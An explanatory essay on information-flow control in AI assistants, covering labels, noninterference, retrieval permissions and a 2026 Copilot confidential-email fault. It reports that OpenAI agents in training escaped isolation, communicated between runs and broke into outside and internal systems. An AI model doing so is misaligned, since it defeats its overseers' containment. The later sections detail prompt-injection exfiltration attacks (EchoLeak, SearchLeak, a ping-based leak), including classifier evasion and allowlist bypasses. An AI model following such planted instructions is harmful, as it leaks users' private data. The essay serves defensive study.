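# Information-flow controls in AI systems and the paths they leave unguarded

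## Paths, labels and what full coverage means

Information-flow control is the part of computer security that deals with where data may go after a program has read it. It took shape in the 1970s on shared computers, where a program allowed to read a secret file could copy the contents into a file that anyone could open. AI systems have brought the problem back. In an assistant that reads an organisation's documents and uses software tools, information travels along a dozen or so paths. Each path runs from a source, where information enters, to a sink, where it leaves or has an effect. Developers often state a safety property for the whole system ("client addresses do not leave the agency") but enforce it on only one path.

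### How information moves through an assistant

Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, a design in which a language model answers each question using documents fetched for that question. The organisation splits its documents into passages and indexes them, usually by turning each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the closest passages and adds them to the text the model receives with the question. The model can repeat anything in that text, so if the search program fetches a passage the user should not see, the answer can reveal it.

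An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a file search, a web search and an email sender. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments, such as search terms or the recipient and text of an email. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and asks for the next step, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. In conventional software, a programmer decides in advance which components call which. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's calls are determined only while it runs. They depend on text that mixes instructions with whatever the agent has just fetched, so a developer cannot tell from the code where a client's address will go.

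The same mixture makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, the model treats text in the data it reads, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code file, as an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. It grants that such defences can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks, but it treats the model as untrusted and puts the binding checks outside it. Prompt injection matters for information flow because it lets an outsider choose the path that data takes, though data can also take an unguarded path with no attacker involved.

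In an invented example, a benefits office uses an AI agent that can search client files, look things up on the web, write letters and send email. The office has a rule that a client's home address must not leave the agency. One client, who has moved away from a violent partner, now lives at 14 Mill Lane. The developers enforce the rule with a check on the email tool. Before a message goes to an outside recipient, the check compares its text with the addresses in the client database and blocks any match. The check covers only email, but the address could also leave the agency in a web search or a letter.

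| Path | What travels on it | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Questions, pasted text, uploaded files | A caseworker pastes in a letter that contains the address |
| Link parameters | Text inside a web link that opens the assistant with a question already filled in | A link in an incoming email starts a search of client files |
| Retrieved documents | Passages that the search program adds to the model's text | The client's file |
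| Tool results | Whatever a tool sends back | A web page on rent limits, perhaps with planted instructions |
| Tool arguments | Whatever the model writes into a tool call | The address, as part of a web search or an email |
| Rendered output | Text, links and images on the user's screen; loading an image sends a request to the server that hosts it | An image link with the client's address inside it |
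| Messages between agents | Tasks and partial results | A letter-writing agent receives the whole file |
| Memory | Notes that the system keeps for later sessions | The address turns up in another caseworker's session |
| Logs | Records of prompts, tool calls and errors | A monitoring company stores the assistant's search terms |
| Generated files | Letters, spreadsheets, slides | A spreadsheet for a contractor has the address in a hidden column |
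| Model provider | All the text the model processes, when another company runs the model | The client's file goes to the provider at every step |
| Timing and size | How long a reply takes and how much data it contains | Replies about clients with a protected address run longer |

Real attacks have combined several of these paths. In one case that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reviews, a document or website planted instructions in the memory feature of OpenAI's ChatGPT app for Mac computers. The app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. The instructions came in as a document and persisted in memory, and the conversations went out as rendered output. The paper analyses eleven attacks on agents and finds an information-flow failure in each. The researchers picked the eleven as representative,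 so the result doesn't show how common such failures are, but the attacks span products from several companies.

### Permission to read and permission to pass on

Access control determines whether a person or program may read an item. The benefits assistant is rightly allowed to read the client's address, because it needs the address to work out what the client is entitled to. Access control doesn't govern what happens after that, and the address remains in the model's context, where any later step can use it.

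Controlling who can access information is different from controlling where it goes afterward, and the literature drew this distinction early. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) ranked protection systems by what they could express, and put at the top those that keep some control over information after releasing it. They called this "putting strings on information". For example, a taxpayer may give income details to a tax adviser but not want the adviser to pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) separated the right to access information from the right to disseminate it and concluded that a practical system needs controls on both. The distinction is now standard in administrative language. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53),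 a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, includes an information-flow enforcement control, AC-4, that covers where information can travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information".

The distinction matters at more points when agents are involved. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has a second agent review it and delivers it to a named recipient. The assistant needs separate permission to read the records, to send them to a hosted service for processing, to share the draft with the reviewing agent and to release the final text. Permission to read the records does not cover sending them to the hosted service, because the service belongs to somebody else.

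Restrictions can also be lost between components that each work correctly. In another of their examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, and the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. Because that permission is valid, the mail service will send anything to anyone. Similarly, the benefits assistant may read client files and search the web, but none of its permissions addresses whether it may put a file's contents into a search.

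### Labels and the flow rule

Information-flow control gives each piece of data a label that records who may see the data (confidentiality) or how far anyone can trust it (integrity). In the benefits office, a confidentiality label can be a set of categories. The client's address has the label {address}, a doctor's note has {health}, and the rent limits on a government website have the empty set, { }. A sink's label lists the categories the sink may receive: {address, health} for a caseworker's screen, {health} for an outside medical assessor, and { } for a web search or an ordinary outside email.

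The notation a ⊑ b means that label a is no more restrictive than label b. When labels are sets of categories, this means that every category in a is also in b. Data labelled a may reach a sink labelled b only if a ⊑ b. The doctor's note may go to the assessor, since {health} ⊑ {health}. The address may not go into a web search, since {address} ⊑ { } is false. Some labels, such as {address} and {health}, cannot be compared, because neither set contains the other. Denning used the same construction with medical, financial and criminal records, and treated the military scale from unclassified to top secret as the simpler case in which every pair of labels can be compared.

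Mixed data takes the join of its parts' labels, written a ⊔ b, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each part's label. For sets of categories the join is the union, so a letter that draws on both the address and the doctor's note has the label {address, health} and may go to the caseworker but not to the assessor. Denning derived this rule from consistency. If a result could have a less restrictive label than one of its parts, a program could strip the label from a secret number by adding zero to it. And if two items may each flow to a sink separately, a program could combine them there, so the rule has to let the combination through too. A finite set of labels with such an order, a join for every pair and a lowest label forms a lattice, which gives her model its name.

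The order is also transitive, meaning that if a ⊑ b and b ⊑ c, then a ⊑ c. A chain of steps is therefore safe whenever each step is safe, and software can check each flow separately without tracing the whole path. This works only if the label stays with the data. A logging library that writes a tool call to disk as plain text drops the label, so the program that later sends the log to a monitoring company has no label to check.

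An older scheme gets the same effect from two access rules. Bell and LaPadula, working on military systems in the early 1970s, gave each running program a clearance. As Denning restates the scheme, a program with clearance p may read an item labelled a only if a ⊑ p, and may write to a place labelled b only if p ⊑ b. Anything that travels from a to b through the program therefore satisfies a ⊑ b. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, treats Denning's axioms as the theory behind this family of models. The rules are blunt, so an assistant cleared to read addresses could not write to any outside sink, even to look up the town hall's opening hours.

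Biba later reversed the scheme to protect integrity, where the danger is bad data getting in. Here "trusted" ⊑ "untrusted", and the join of the two is "untrusted". If the benefits assistant reads a web page and then decides whom to email, the choice of recipient is untrusted, and an email tool that accepts only trusted recipients rejects it. The rule blocks a prompt injection at that sink even if nobody recognises the planted text.

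Nobody can yet show which parts of a language model's input shaped a given output. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption is therefore that the output's label is the join of all the input labels. This leads to label creep, in which restrictive labels build up until the system can do little useful work, so working systems need exceptions. Declassification is a deliberate, authorised relaxation of a confidentiality label, as when a supervisor at the benefits office approves sending the address to a court. Endorsement, the counterpart for integrity, lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Deciding who may grant such exceptions, and for exactly which data, is an old problem that the paper lists as still unsolved.

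### Noninterference

Labels are a mechanism. The property that they are meant to secure is noninterference: changing secret inputs changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see. Let p stand for all the public input to a system and s for the secrets, and let O(p, s) be everything an outside observer can see of a run. The system has noninterference if

O(p, s) = O(p, s′) for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′.

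For the benefits office, imagine two runs with the same request, the same web pages and the same files, except that the client's file gives 14 Mill Lane in one run and 9 Station Road in the other. If anyone outside the agency can tell the runs apart, something about the address has got out, whether or not the street name appears anywhere. (Language models pick their words partly at random, so a fair comparison holds the random choices fixed or compares the probabilities of each output.)

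Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the idea in a slightly different form, by deleting commands instead of changing secrets. They modelled a system as a machine that takes a sequence w of commands from its users and shows each user some output. Write view(u, w) for what user u sees after w, and w∖G for the same sequence with every command from a group of users G removed. The group G does not interfere with a second group G′ if

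view(u, w) = view(u, w∖G) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

The definition is strict, but it covers only what its model includes. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that the machine's output function contains all the information the system gives its users, and they did not try to describe what users learn by other routes. They also set aside inference, in which someone works out a forbidden fact from permitted ones. Current work has the same limit. Zhou and Zhang report that LLMbda, a formal treatment of conversations and generated code, comes with machine-checked proofs of noninterference, but these proofs hold only for the outputs in LLMbda's model.

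So the verdict on a system depends on what O includes. Suppose a caseworker asks the benefits assistant to check whether the client's new rent qualifies for a supplement and to tell the housing association. The assistant opens the file and searches the web for the local rent limit. Its query contains "14 Mill Lane", so the search company receives the address. The surrounding program records the tool call and its arguments in a log that an outside monitoring company hosts. Finally, the assistant writes an email telling the housing association that the rent is within the limit. The check finds no address in the email and lets it through.

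If the rent qualifies in both runs, the email is identical, so noninterference holds for this request when O contains only outside email. It fails when O also contains the search terms and log entries, because these differ between the runs and two lists of observations match only if every item matches. So "the email tool sends no client's address outside" is true here, but "a client's address does not leave the agency" is false, even though no one attacked the system and the check worked correctly. Fixing the search would not fix the log, which also records the results of tool calls, the first of which was the client's file.

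### Explicit flows, implicit flows and side channels

The search query is an explicit flow because a step copies the secret, or something computed from it, into a place where others can read it. Filters that look for particular text can catch explicit flows if they are on the path the data takes and the text still appears in the form they look for.

An implicit flow passes through a branch. Suppose the office has two standard letters to landlords and uses the second only for clients at a protected address. The second letter asks the landlord to reply through the office. Neither letter contains an address, so the email check passes both. The landlord still learns from the choice of letter that the client is in hiding, even though the letter went out on the one path the check guards.

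Denning showed that tracking labels while a program runs can miss such flows even when the tracker raises a label at every write that depends on a secret. Suppose the secret is whether the client has a protected address, and two flags, c and b, start out false and public. The program sets c to true if the client has no protected address, then sets b to true if c is still false. For a client with a protected address, the first step writes nothing, so c stays false and public, and the second step sets b to true with a public label because c is public. For any other client, the first step sets c to true and marks it secret, and the second step leaves b false and public. In both cases b ends up equal to the secret but labelled public. The tracker misses the leak because it does not raise c's label when the write to c is skipped. Denning's remedy was to analyse the program beforehand and raise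 the label of c whether or not the write occurs. When an agent makes its choices inside a language model, there is no program text to analyse for those choices.

A side channel carries information through timing, size or other behaviour instead of content. In the classic study, *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. The obvious routes he listed were keeping the data in memory until the owner calls the program, writing it to a file and sending a message. The program could also encode a few bits in its bill, which the owner has to see, or vary the load on the machine, which another program can detect from how slowly it runs. Lampson called routes like the last one covert channels because they were not meant to carry information.

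Lampson's programs are written to leak data, but a system that isn't can reveal information in the same ways. An eavesdropper who studies only the pattern of messages is doing traffic analysis, which Saltzer and Schroeder already knew by that name. Denning's model excludes covert channels. Lampson's solution for closing them might require slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity, and he suggested a less demanding alternative in which the customer accepts some leakage and limits its rate.

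### Complete mediation and the list of paths

The email check violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which says that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For information flows, the principle requires every route out of the system to pass through a check. The component that does the checking is called a reference monitor, and NIST requires it to be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyse and test completely. The checks can be split among several points, such as each tool and the network's edge, provided that together they cover every route out.

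That condition is easy to get wrong, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two examples from major AI companies. In one, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for the network-testing command ping. Ping first looks up the name of the machine it will contact. Hidden instructions in a code file could make the agent put secrets into that name, and the lookup would then send them out.

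OpenAI agents in internal training and evaluation had no direct route to the internet, and some of the model's own safeguards were switched off. The agents could reach a shared software package service that could make outside requests for them. They also used it to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that every mechanism users share is a potential path between them.

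To know that a set of checks is complete, one must know all the paths, and no procedure is certain to find them. Lampson held that a trustworthy supervisor program must enumerate every possible channel and block each one, but that for any system of even moderate complexity there is unlikely to be a rigorous way of finding them all. He settled for the examples he could think of. Saltzer and Schroeder attributed the difficulty to the requirement being negative, since proving that no unauthorised use can occur means showing that one has anticipated every threat. They also noted that flaws which open unwanted paths do not show up in normal use because it does not exercise them. The benefits office could therefore run for years without an email problem and still have such a flaw.

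Coverage is meaningful only against a stated list of paths. It is the share of those paths on which a control can both read the data and act on it. A nightly scan of the logs can read the address but runs too late to stop it. A firewall can block the connection to the search company but cannot read an encrypted query. The email check meets both conditions for one tool, which is only part of one row in the table above.

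A useful claim about coverage names the paths covered and gives a date. A percentage would mislead, because anyone can reach full coverage by listing only a few paths, and because some paths carry much more information than others. The date matters because tools change. Zhou and Zhang note that a tool which begins to forward data to an outside service creates a new disclosure even if its name and arguments stay the same.

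In the NIST catalogue, AC-4 requires an organisation to enforce its own policies on flows within and between systems. An enhancement to it compares labels, so that a Top Secret item cannot flow to a destination labelled Secret. The guidance extends AC-4 to routing and name lookups, the kind of traffic that carried the secrets out of Claude Code. SC-31 addresses what labels miss by calling for an analysis of possible covert storage and timing channels and an estimate of the most that each could carry. NIST concedes that eliminating such channels completely is usually impossible without a significant loss of performance. SC-31 is also easy to omit. NIST publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls based on how much harm a breach could do. CSF Tools' *SC-31*, a reference page on the control, does not list it in any of them, even the one for high-impact systems.

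## Document permissions in retrieval and the 2026 Copilot confidential-email fault

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised users' emails even though their organisations had labelled them confidential and set a policy to exclude them. Copilot Chat is a workplace assistant that answers questions using the emails, documents and chats its user can open. The policy was a form of data loss prevention (DLP), which detects sensitive material and blocks particular uses of it. The policy was switched on but had no effect in the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

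Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and issued an alert on 3 February. According to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, the company blamed a "code issue" and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem. A week later, Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives that date as the day customers first reported the fault, but The Stack found it unclear whether the date referred to those reports or to an update that broke the policy. On 19 February, Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the last affected systems.

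The fault may have reached the health service in England. *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails*, a news report that credits the BBC, mentions a notice about it on an NHS England support dashboard. The NHS said the fault had exposed no patient information. NHS England's public guidance on Copilot acknowledges that such emails can concern patients. NHS rules tell staff who use Copilot always to label sensitive information, because Copilot can access anything they have permission to view.

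### Permission to read and permission to process

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". That is plausible, because Copilot runs each request with the permissions of the person asking, and that person had written the affected emails. But Microsoft documents the DLP policy as preventing Copilot from accessing an excluded item's content or using it in a response, even if the user can open the item. The restriction on where the text could go next therefore failed, although access control still worked.

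The second property matters even when the reader is authorised. Text in the model's context can end up in a document for other people, and outsiders could extract it through EchoLeak, a Copilot vulnerability covered in the next section. The minimum-necessary standard in US health privacy rules similarly limits authorised staff to the information a task requires.

The policy apparently kept working in other folders, including the inbox. But TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably include whole threads. Copilot might therefore have accessed a confidential email as quoted text in a sent reply, even if the policy blocked the original in the inbox.

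Even without the fault, the policy covered only some paths. Microsoft introduced label-based exclusion in November 2024 and, as Microsoft (2025) announced, extended it to email in the summer of 2025. For email, the documented coverage starts with messages sent on or after 1 January 2025. It excludes calendar invites and files that users upload into a prompt. Read literally, "sent" also excludes drafts, although Microsoft treated them as part of the fault. The policy also didn't cover files on a user's own computer. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, the software looked up a file's label through its SharePoint or OneDrive address, which a local file could lack even if it had the right label. Microsoft has since changed the software to read the label directly.

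Microsoft described the fix for the email fault as a configuration update. Tony Redmond of Office365ITPros tested it by sending a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" with a Confidential label. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. He reported no test of drafts. He noted that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so checking that folder before release should have been easy. When he wrote, Microsoft had not explained whether the flaw had always existed or had been introduced by a later change.

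The repair does not protect sensitive emails that nobody has labelled. Microsoft plans a further control to exclude unlabelled sensitive files and emails from answers in Cowork, its Copilot agent, with release estimated for January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

### How a permission travels with a document

A retrieval system copies documents out of the place where their permissions are stored, so it must carry those permissions through every step to keep the same protection. The documentation for Azure AI Search, a Microsoft service for building such systems, shows where the permissions can be lost.

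1. **Source system.** The benefits office's file store records who may open a client's file. The file may have its own list of readers or inherit one from its folder.
2. **Splitting.** The passages are new records, so the indexing program must copy the file's permissions onto each one. In Azure AI Search, if a developer does not set up this copying for sensitivity labels, the service does not filter the passages by label.
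3. **Embedding.** The numbers that represent a passage, called its embedding, come from its text and need the same protection. Most systems store the permission beside them, though *Trans-RAG* and other schemes that *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) reviews build it into the numbers, so that a question matches only passages under the same policy.
4. **Index.** The index holds the passages, their embeddings and a copy of the permissions. Copies can be incomplete. For SharePoint files, Microsoft supports up to 1,000 permission entries per file and warns that searches may not enforce any beyond that.
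5. **Search.** The service compares the user's identity with the stored permissions and returns passages the user may read.
6. **Context.** Azure AI Search can return each passage's sensitivity label with it, but the application that passes the text to the model has to act on the label.
7. **Answer.** The answer takes the join of the labels of all the passages in the context.

Even when all seven steps are done correctly, they only reproduce the permissions at the source, which are often too broad. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), security experts say the problem with Copilot is how much employees already have permission to see.

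### Filtering before and after the search

The search step can apply permissions before or after it ranks the passages. Suppose the benefits office has two users: Amina, a caseworker, and Ben, a trainee who may read only general guidance. The index holds four passages. Someone asks whether a client qualifies for a rent supplement, and the system passes the two closest matches to the model.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Amina may read | Ben may read |
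|---|---|---|---|
| P1: the client's address and rent | 0.92 | Yes | Yes, until the office revokes it; assume no here |
| P2: a doctor's note about the client | 0.87 | Yes | No |
| P3: local rent limits | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| P4: a guide to rent supplements | 0.74 | Yes | Yes |

Ben could read P1 while he was helping with the case, but the office has since revoked that permission. Assume for now that the index is up to date.

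Write D for all the passages, A(u) for those that user u may read, and top₂(S) for the two passages in a set S closest to the question. The two designs return:

- filtering before: top₂(A(u))
- filtering after: top₂(D) ∩ A(u)

Amina gets P1 and P2 either way. Ben gets P3 and P4 if the system filters before searching. If it filters afterwards, the search picks P1 and P2, the filter removes both, and Ben gets nothing, although he may read P3 and P4 and they would have helped him. The empty result also reveals something about documents he may not read, because he would have received P3 and P4 if P1 and P2 were not in the index. This dependence violates noninterference even though no forbidden text reaches him.

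If the system fetched all four passages and then filtered them, Ben would get the right two. But in a larger index, any fixed number of results can fill up with forbidden passages. Filtering after the search also leaves the filter as the only safeguard between those passages and the model, because the index has already released them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore rates this method as insufficient on its own. In its worked example, the system filters during the search, filters again afterwards as a backstop, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate part of the index.

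Measurements give qualified support to early filtering. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which fetching first and checking permissions later exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested stored memories and found that searches without permission checks put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 contexts, while checking permissions before ranking put none into 200,000. A late filter also kept every forbidden item out of the context and found as much of the permitted material. However, it worked from a window of 20 results, and the test included only eight distracting items, too few to fill that window.

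Early filtering can use more resources than late filtering. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) considers a separate index for each combination of roles, which needs no filter but stores a passage once for every role that shares it. When a user is allowed to read most of the collection, one index with late filtering is more efficient.

Copilot's label policy behaves like a late filter, because excluded emails can still appear as citations and Copilot told Redmond it had found one. This does little harm when the user can open the email anyway. In the case of Amina and Ben, it would reveal that a confidential document exists.

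### Revoked permissions that survive in the index

Now suppose the index copies permissions at two o'clock each morning, and the office revokes Ben's access to the client's file at ten. If Ben asks his question at eleven, the file store would not open the file for him, but the index still lists him as a reader, so even a correctly working filter lets P1 through.

The next night's run may not fix this. For SharePoint files in Azure AI Search, Microsoft says that a successful run picks up changes to items with their own permissions, but changes inherited from a folder, library or site need an explicit refresh. If the office removed Ben from the folder, he could keep his access to P1 until someone requested a refresh. Group membership can also be out of date. Amazon Bedrock uses previously collected data to determine a user's groups, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, so removing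 Ben from a group would presumably take effect only after the next collection.

Caches cause the same problem for content. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed that a document could still influence Copilot's answers after its owner had deleted it. A late filter helps if it checks the few selected passages against the source system's current permissions. Checking them against the index again would use the same outdated permissions.

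### Flow policies inside the database

Permission filters decide which records a user can read, but they do not limit how a query combines them. Suppose the benefits office lets an agent read every record in its client database and publish total rents by street. If only one client lives on Mill Lane, the published total for Mill Lane is that client's rent.

In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) propose that the database itself enforce rules against such results, an approach they call data flow control. In FlowGuard, their first policy language, an administrator names a table, sets a condition on the records behind each output row, and chooses whether a violation removes the row or stops the query. The office could require every published row to draw on at least three clients. FlowGuard would then rewrite the agent's query so that the database counts the clients behind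 each total and drops the Mill Lane row. The rule applies however the agent writes its query, and no language model has to judge the result.

The condition concerns provenance, the account of which input records produced an output. Database researchers write provenance as a polynomial, with × for records that a query joins and + for records that it aggregates. If a query joins record a to b₁ and b₂ and adds up the results, the provenance is

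a × b₁ + a × b₂.

To save time, the database may add up the b records first, which gives a × (b₁ + b₂). The answer is the same, but a policy that counted the terms would get three here and four in the expanded form, (a × b₁) + (a × b₂). FlowGuard always uses the expanded form, so a policy's verdict doesn't depend on how the database runs the query.

FlowGuard added almost no running time to most queries in an early test with one simple policy. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) reports similar results for FlowGuard's successor, Passant, on five database engines. Passant guarantees enforcement for each query of a kind it supports. It does not yet support negation ("clients with no current claim") or recursion.

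The guarantee applies only to individual queries. Suppose the office has five clients, four on Station Road and one on Mill Lane. An agent can ask for the total rent of all five and then for the Station Road total. Both results draw on at least three clients, so both pass, and subtracting the second from the first gives the Mill Lane client's rent. Summers and colleagues list such sequences as an open problem, along with efficient enforcement of policies that span several tables. The database also has no control over outside tools, so it cannot stop an agent from emailing a permitted row to someone. The proposed defence against prompt injection relies on a column that marks records as sanitised, so planted text gets through if its record is wrongly marked.

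### Guardrails that read retrieved documents

Some systems instead use a guardrail, a separate model that classifies a user's question or the assistant's answer as safe or unsafe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson et al., 2025) tested whether adding harmless retrieved documents changes those verdicts. A robust guardrail gives the same verdict on a question with or without the documents. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the two verdicts differ.

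The study tested five guardrails: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. The researchers took 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks and added the five best-matching Wikipedia extracts to each. For the output test, they collected 54,179 answers from eight models and ran each guardrail on every answer twice, once with the original question and once with the version containing documents. They also tested 1,569 harmless questions.

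| What the guardrail judged | Average flip rate | Share of flips from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 10.9% | 72% |
| Answers to harmful questions | 8.4% | 64%, in a hand-checked sample of 150 flips |
| Harmless questions | About 14% | 33% |

The documents tended to push verdicts on questions towards "safe", which corrected some false alarms but made the guardrails miss harmful requests. One document was enough to cause many of the flips, and adding more made little difference. Randomly chosen documents also caused flips. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved text lowered the flip rate in most cases, but for four of the five input guardrails it raised the share of flips that went from right to wrong. The researchers could fully test the effect of more reasoning on only one model, where it cut the flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for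 answers.

These rates come from older models and one document collection, and they concern harmful content, so they do not predict how often a filter for client addresses would fail. They do show why testing a guardrail without documents is a poor check of the retrieval path. A guardrail that reads only the question and the answer lets retrieved passages reach the model unchecked, while one that also reads the passages receives input unlike what it was tested on. Copilot leaves a similar gap for uploaded files, since Microsoft says its DLP check on prompts scans the text a user types but not the files attached to it.

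Even a perfectly consistent classifier can't enforce permissions if its only input is the text, because permissions depend on who is asking. The passage with the client's address is the same whether Amina or Ben asks for it, so the classifier must either withhold it from Amina, who is allowed to read it, or release it to Ben, who isn't.

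## Outgoing links, images and files in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers disclosed a series of attacks that made Microsoft's Copilot assistants send private data to outside servers. Unlike the confidential-email fault, in which Copilot processed text it should have left alone, these attacks took data out of the organisation, in several cases inside the web address of an image. Microsoft fixed the flaws behind each attack, and researchers then found other ways to get data out.

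The property at stake is that content from outside an organisation cannot cause a user's private data to leave it. Full noninterference would be too strict here, because users sometimes send private data out on purpose. Let R(e, s) stand for everything that outside servers receive when outsiders have supplied content e and the organisation holds private data s. Suppose that a request to Copilot releases nothing private when the inbox contains only a harmless email e₀, so that R(e₀, s) = R(e₀, s′) for every pair of secrets s and s′. The property then requires

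R(e, s) = R(e, s′) for every e that an outsider could send.

When a benefits caseworker asks Copilot for this week's appointments, no email in the inbox should be able to make it send a client's address to a stranger.

In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for a dangerous combination of three conditions: a system has access to private data, reads content that outsiders can influence, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker who can plant instructions in such a system can use it to steal data, and removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft. Copilot meets the first two by design, because it searches the user's mailbox and anyone can send email there. Its protection therefore depends on recognising planted instructions and blocking the routes by which data can leave.

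### EchoLeak and its four layers

Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak, which became public on 11 June 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. The email covered a range of ordinary office topics, so Copilot's search was likely to fetch part of it when the employee later asked a work question. Instructions in the email told the model to find the most sensitive item in its context and put it in a web address. The owner of a web server can see every address that visitors request from it, so a single request would deliver the data.

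The attack had to get past four layers of protection, one of which was a classifier that scanned incoming text for instructions aimed at the assistant. Aim Labs worded its email as if to the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia argues that such emails are inherently hard to detect because ordinary work email is full of instructions and there are few good examples of real injections for training a classifier.

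Next, a filter removed external links from Copilot's answers before the user could click them. Copilot writes answers in Markdown, a plain-text format in which a link's web address can appear beside the link's text or elsewhere in the answer under a short name. The filter recognised only the first form. Links in the second form still appeared on screen and worked, although the user had to click them.

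Images required no click, because a browser fetches them as soon as it displays the page. Copilot's filter also covered images, but it had the same gap.

The last layer was a Content Security Policy, applied by the browser, in which Microsoft listed the domains from which the Copilot page could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but the version Ravia published has 29 distinct entries, and some of the services behind them fetch any web address they receive. Aim Labs found such a function in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar function in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, needed no action from the employee. The browser sent the image request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the private data.

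Flows are transitive, so under the flow rule a service that forwards data to any address must itself count as an outside sink, whoever owns it. The policy's allowlist wrongly treated Teams as a safe destination because Microsoft runs it, and the browser could check only the first step, the request to Teams.

Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", in which an email from outside the organisation directed the model to data from inside it. The four layers checked for suspicious wording, particular link formats and unapproved domains, but none enforced a rule against such a violation. Another instruction stopped Copilot from citing the email as a source, which made the theft harder for the employee to notice.

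According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, Aim Labs reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025 and it was fully repaired in May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral also compare possible defences. They judge that a strict allowlist, or an image service that accepts only signed addresses, would have stopped the zero-click version even if the model had followed the attacker's instructions. The comparison is theoretical. A note on it refers to "our tests", but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

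### SearchLeak and a check that came too late

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis got data out of Copilot without sending an email for it to retrieve. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes their attack, which started with a link to Copilot Enterprise Search, a tool that finds information in a company's emails, meetings and files. Copilot treated the search query inside the link as instructions to follow as well as words to search for. An attacker could therefore write a request in the link, and Copilot would treat it as the employee's own when the employee clicked. Because the link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to stop it.

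In terms of integrity labels, the system gave an outsider's text the same trust as the employee's own question. Varonis had already used this kind of entry point in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and its researchers were surprised that it also worked on the enterprise version.

The planted request told Copilot to find an email and put its title into an image address. Email titles can be sensitive, since some contain one-time security codes. To guard against dangerous output, Microsoft wrapped Copilot's answer in a format that makes a browser display page code as plain text instead of acting on it. But Copilot shows an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing, and the wrapping came only at the end. The browser had already read the image code and sent the request, with the email title in it, before the wrapping made the answer look harmless on screen.

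Complete mediation failed here because of timing. The sanitiser could read the whole answer, but the browser acted on each part before the sanitiser reached it. Varonis recommends sanitising output when the browser displays it.

The image request still had to satisfy the browser's allowlist, so the attack used Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search takes the address of a picture and fetches it for analysis. The browser contacted Bing, which the policy allowed, and Bing's servers then contacted the attacker's. Bing was on the allowlist that Ravia had published the year before. The Teams route in EchoLeak had also shown that a permitted service can leak data if it fetches addresses on request. Varonis advises organisations to review their allowlists for such services.

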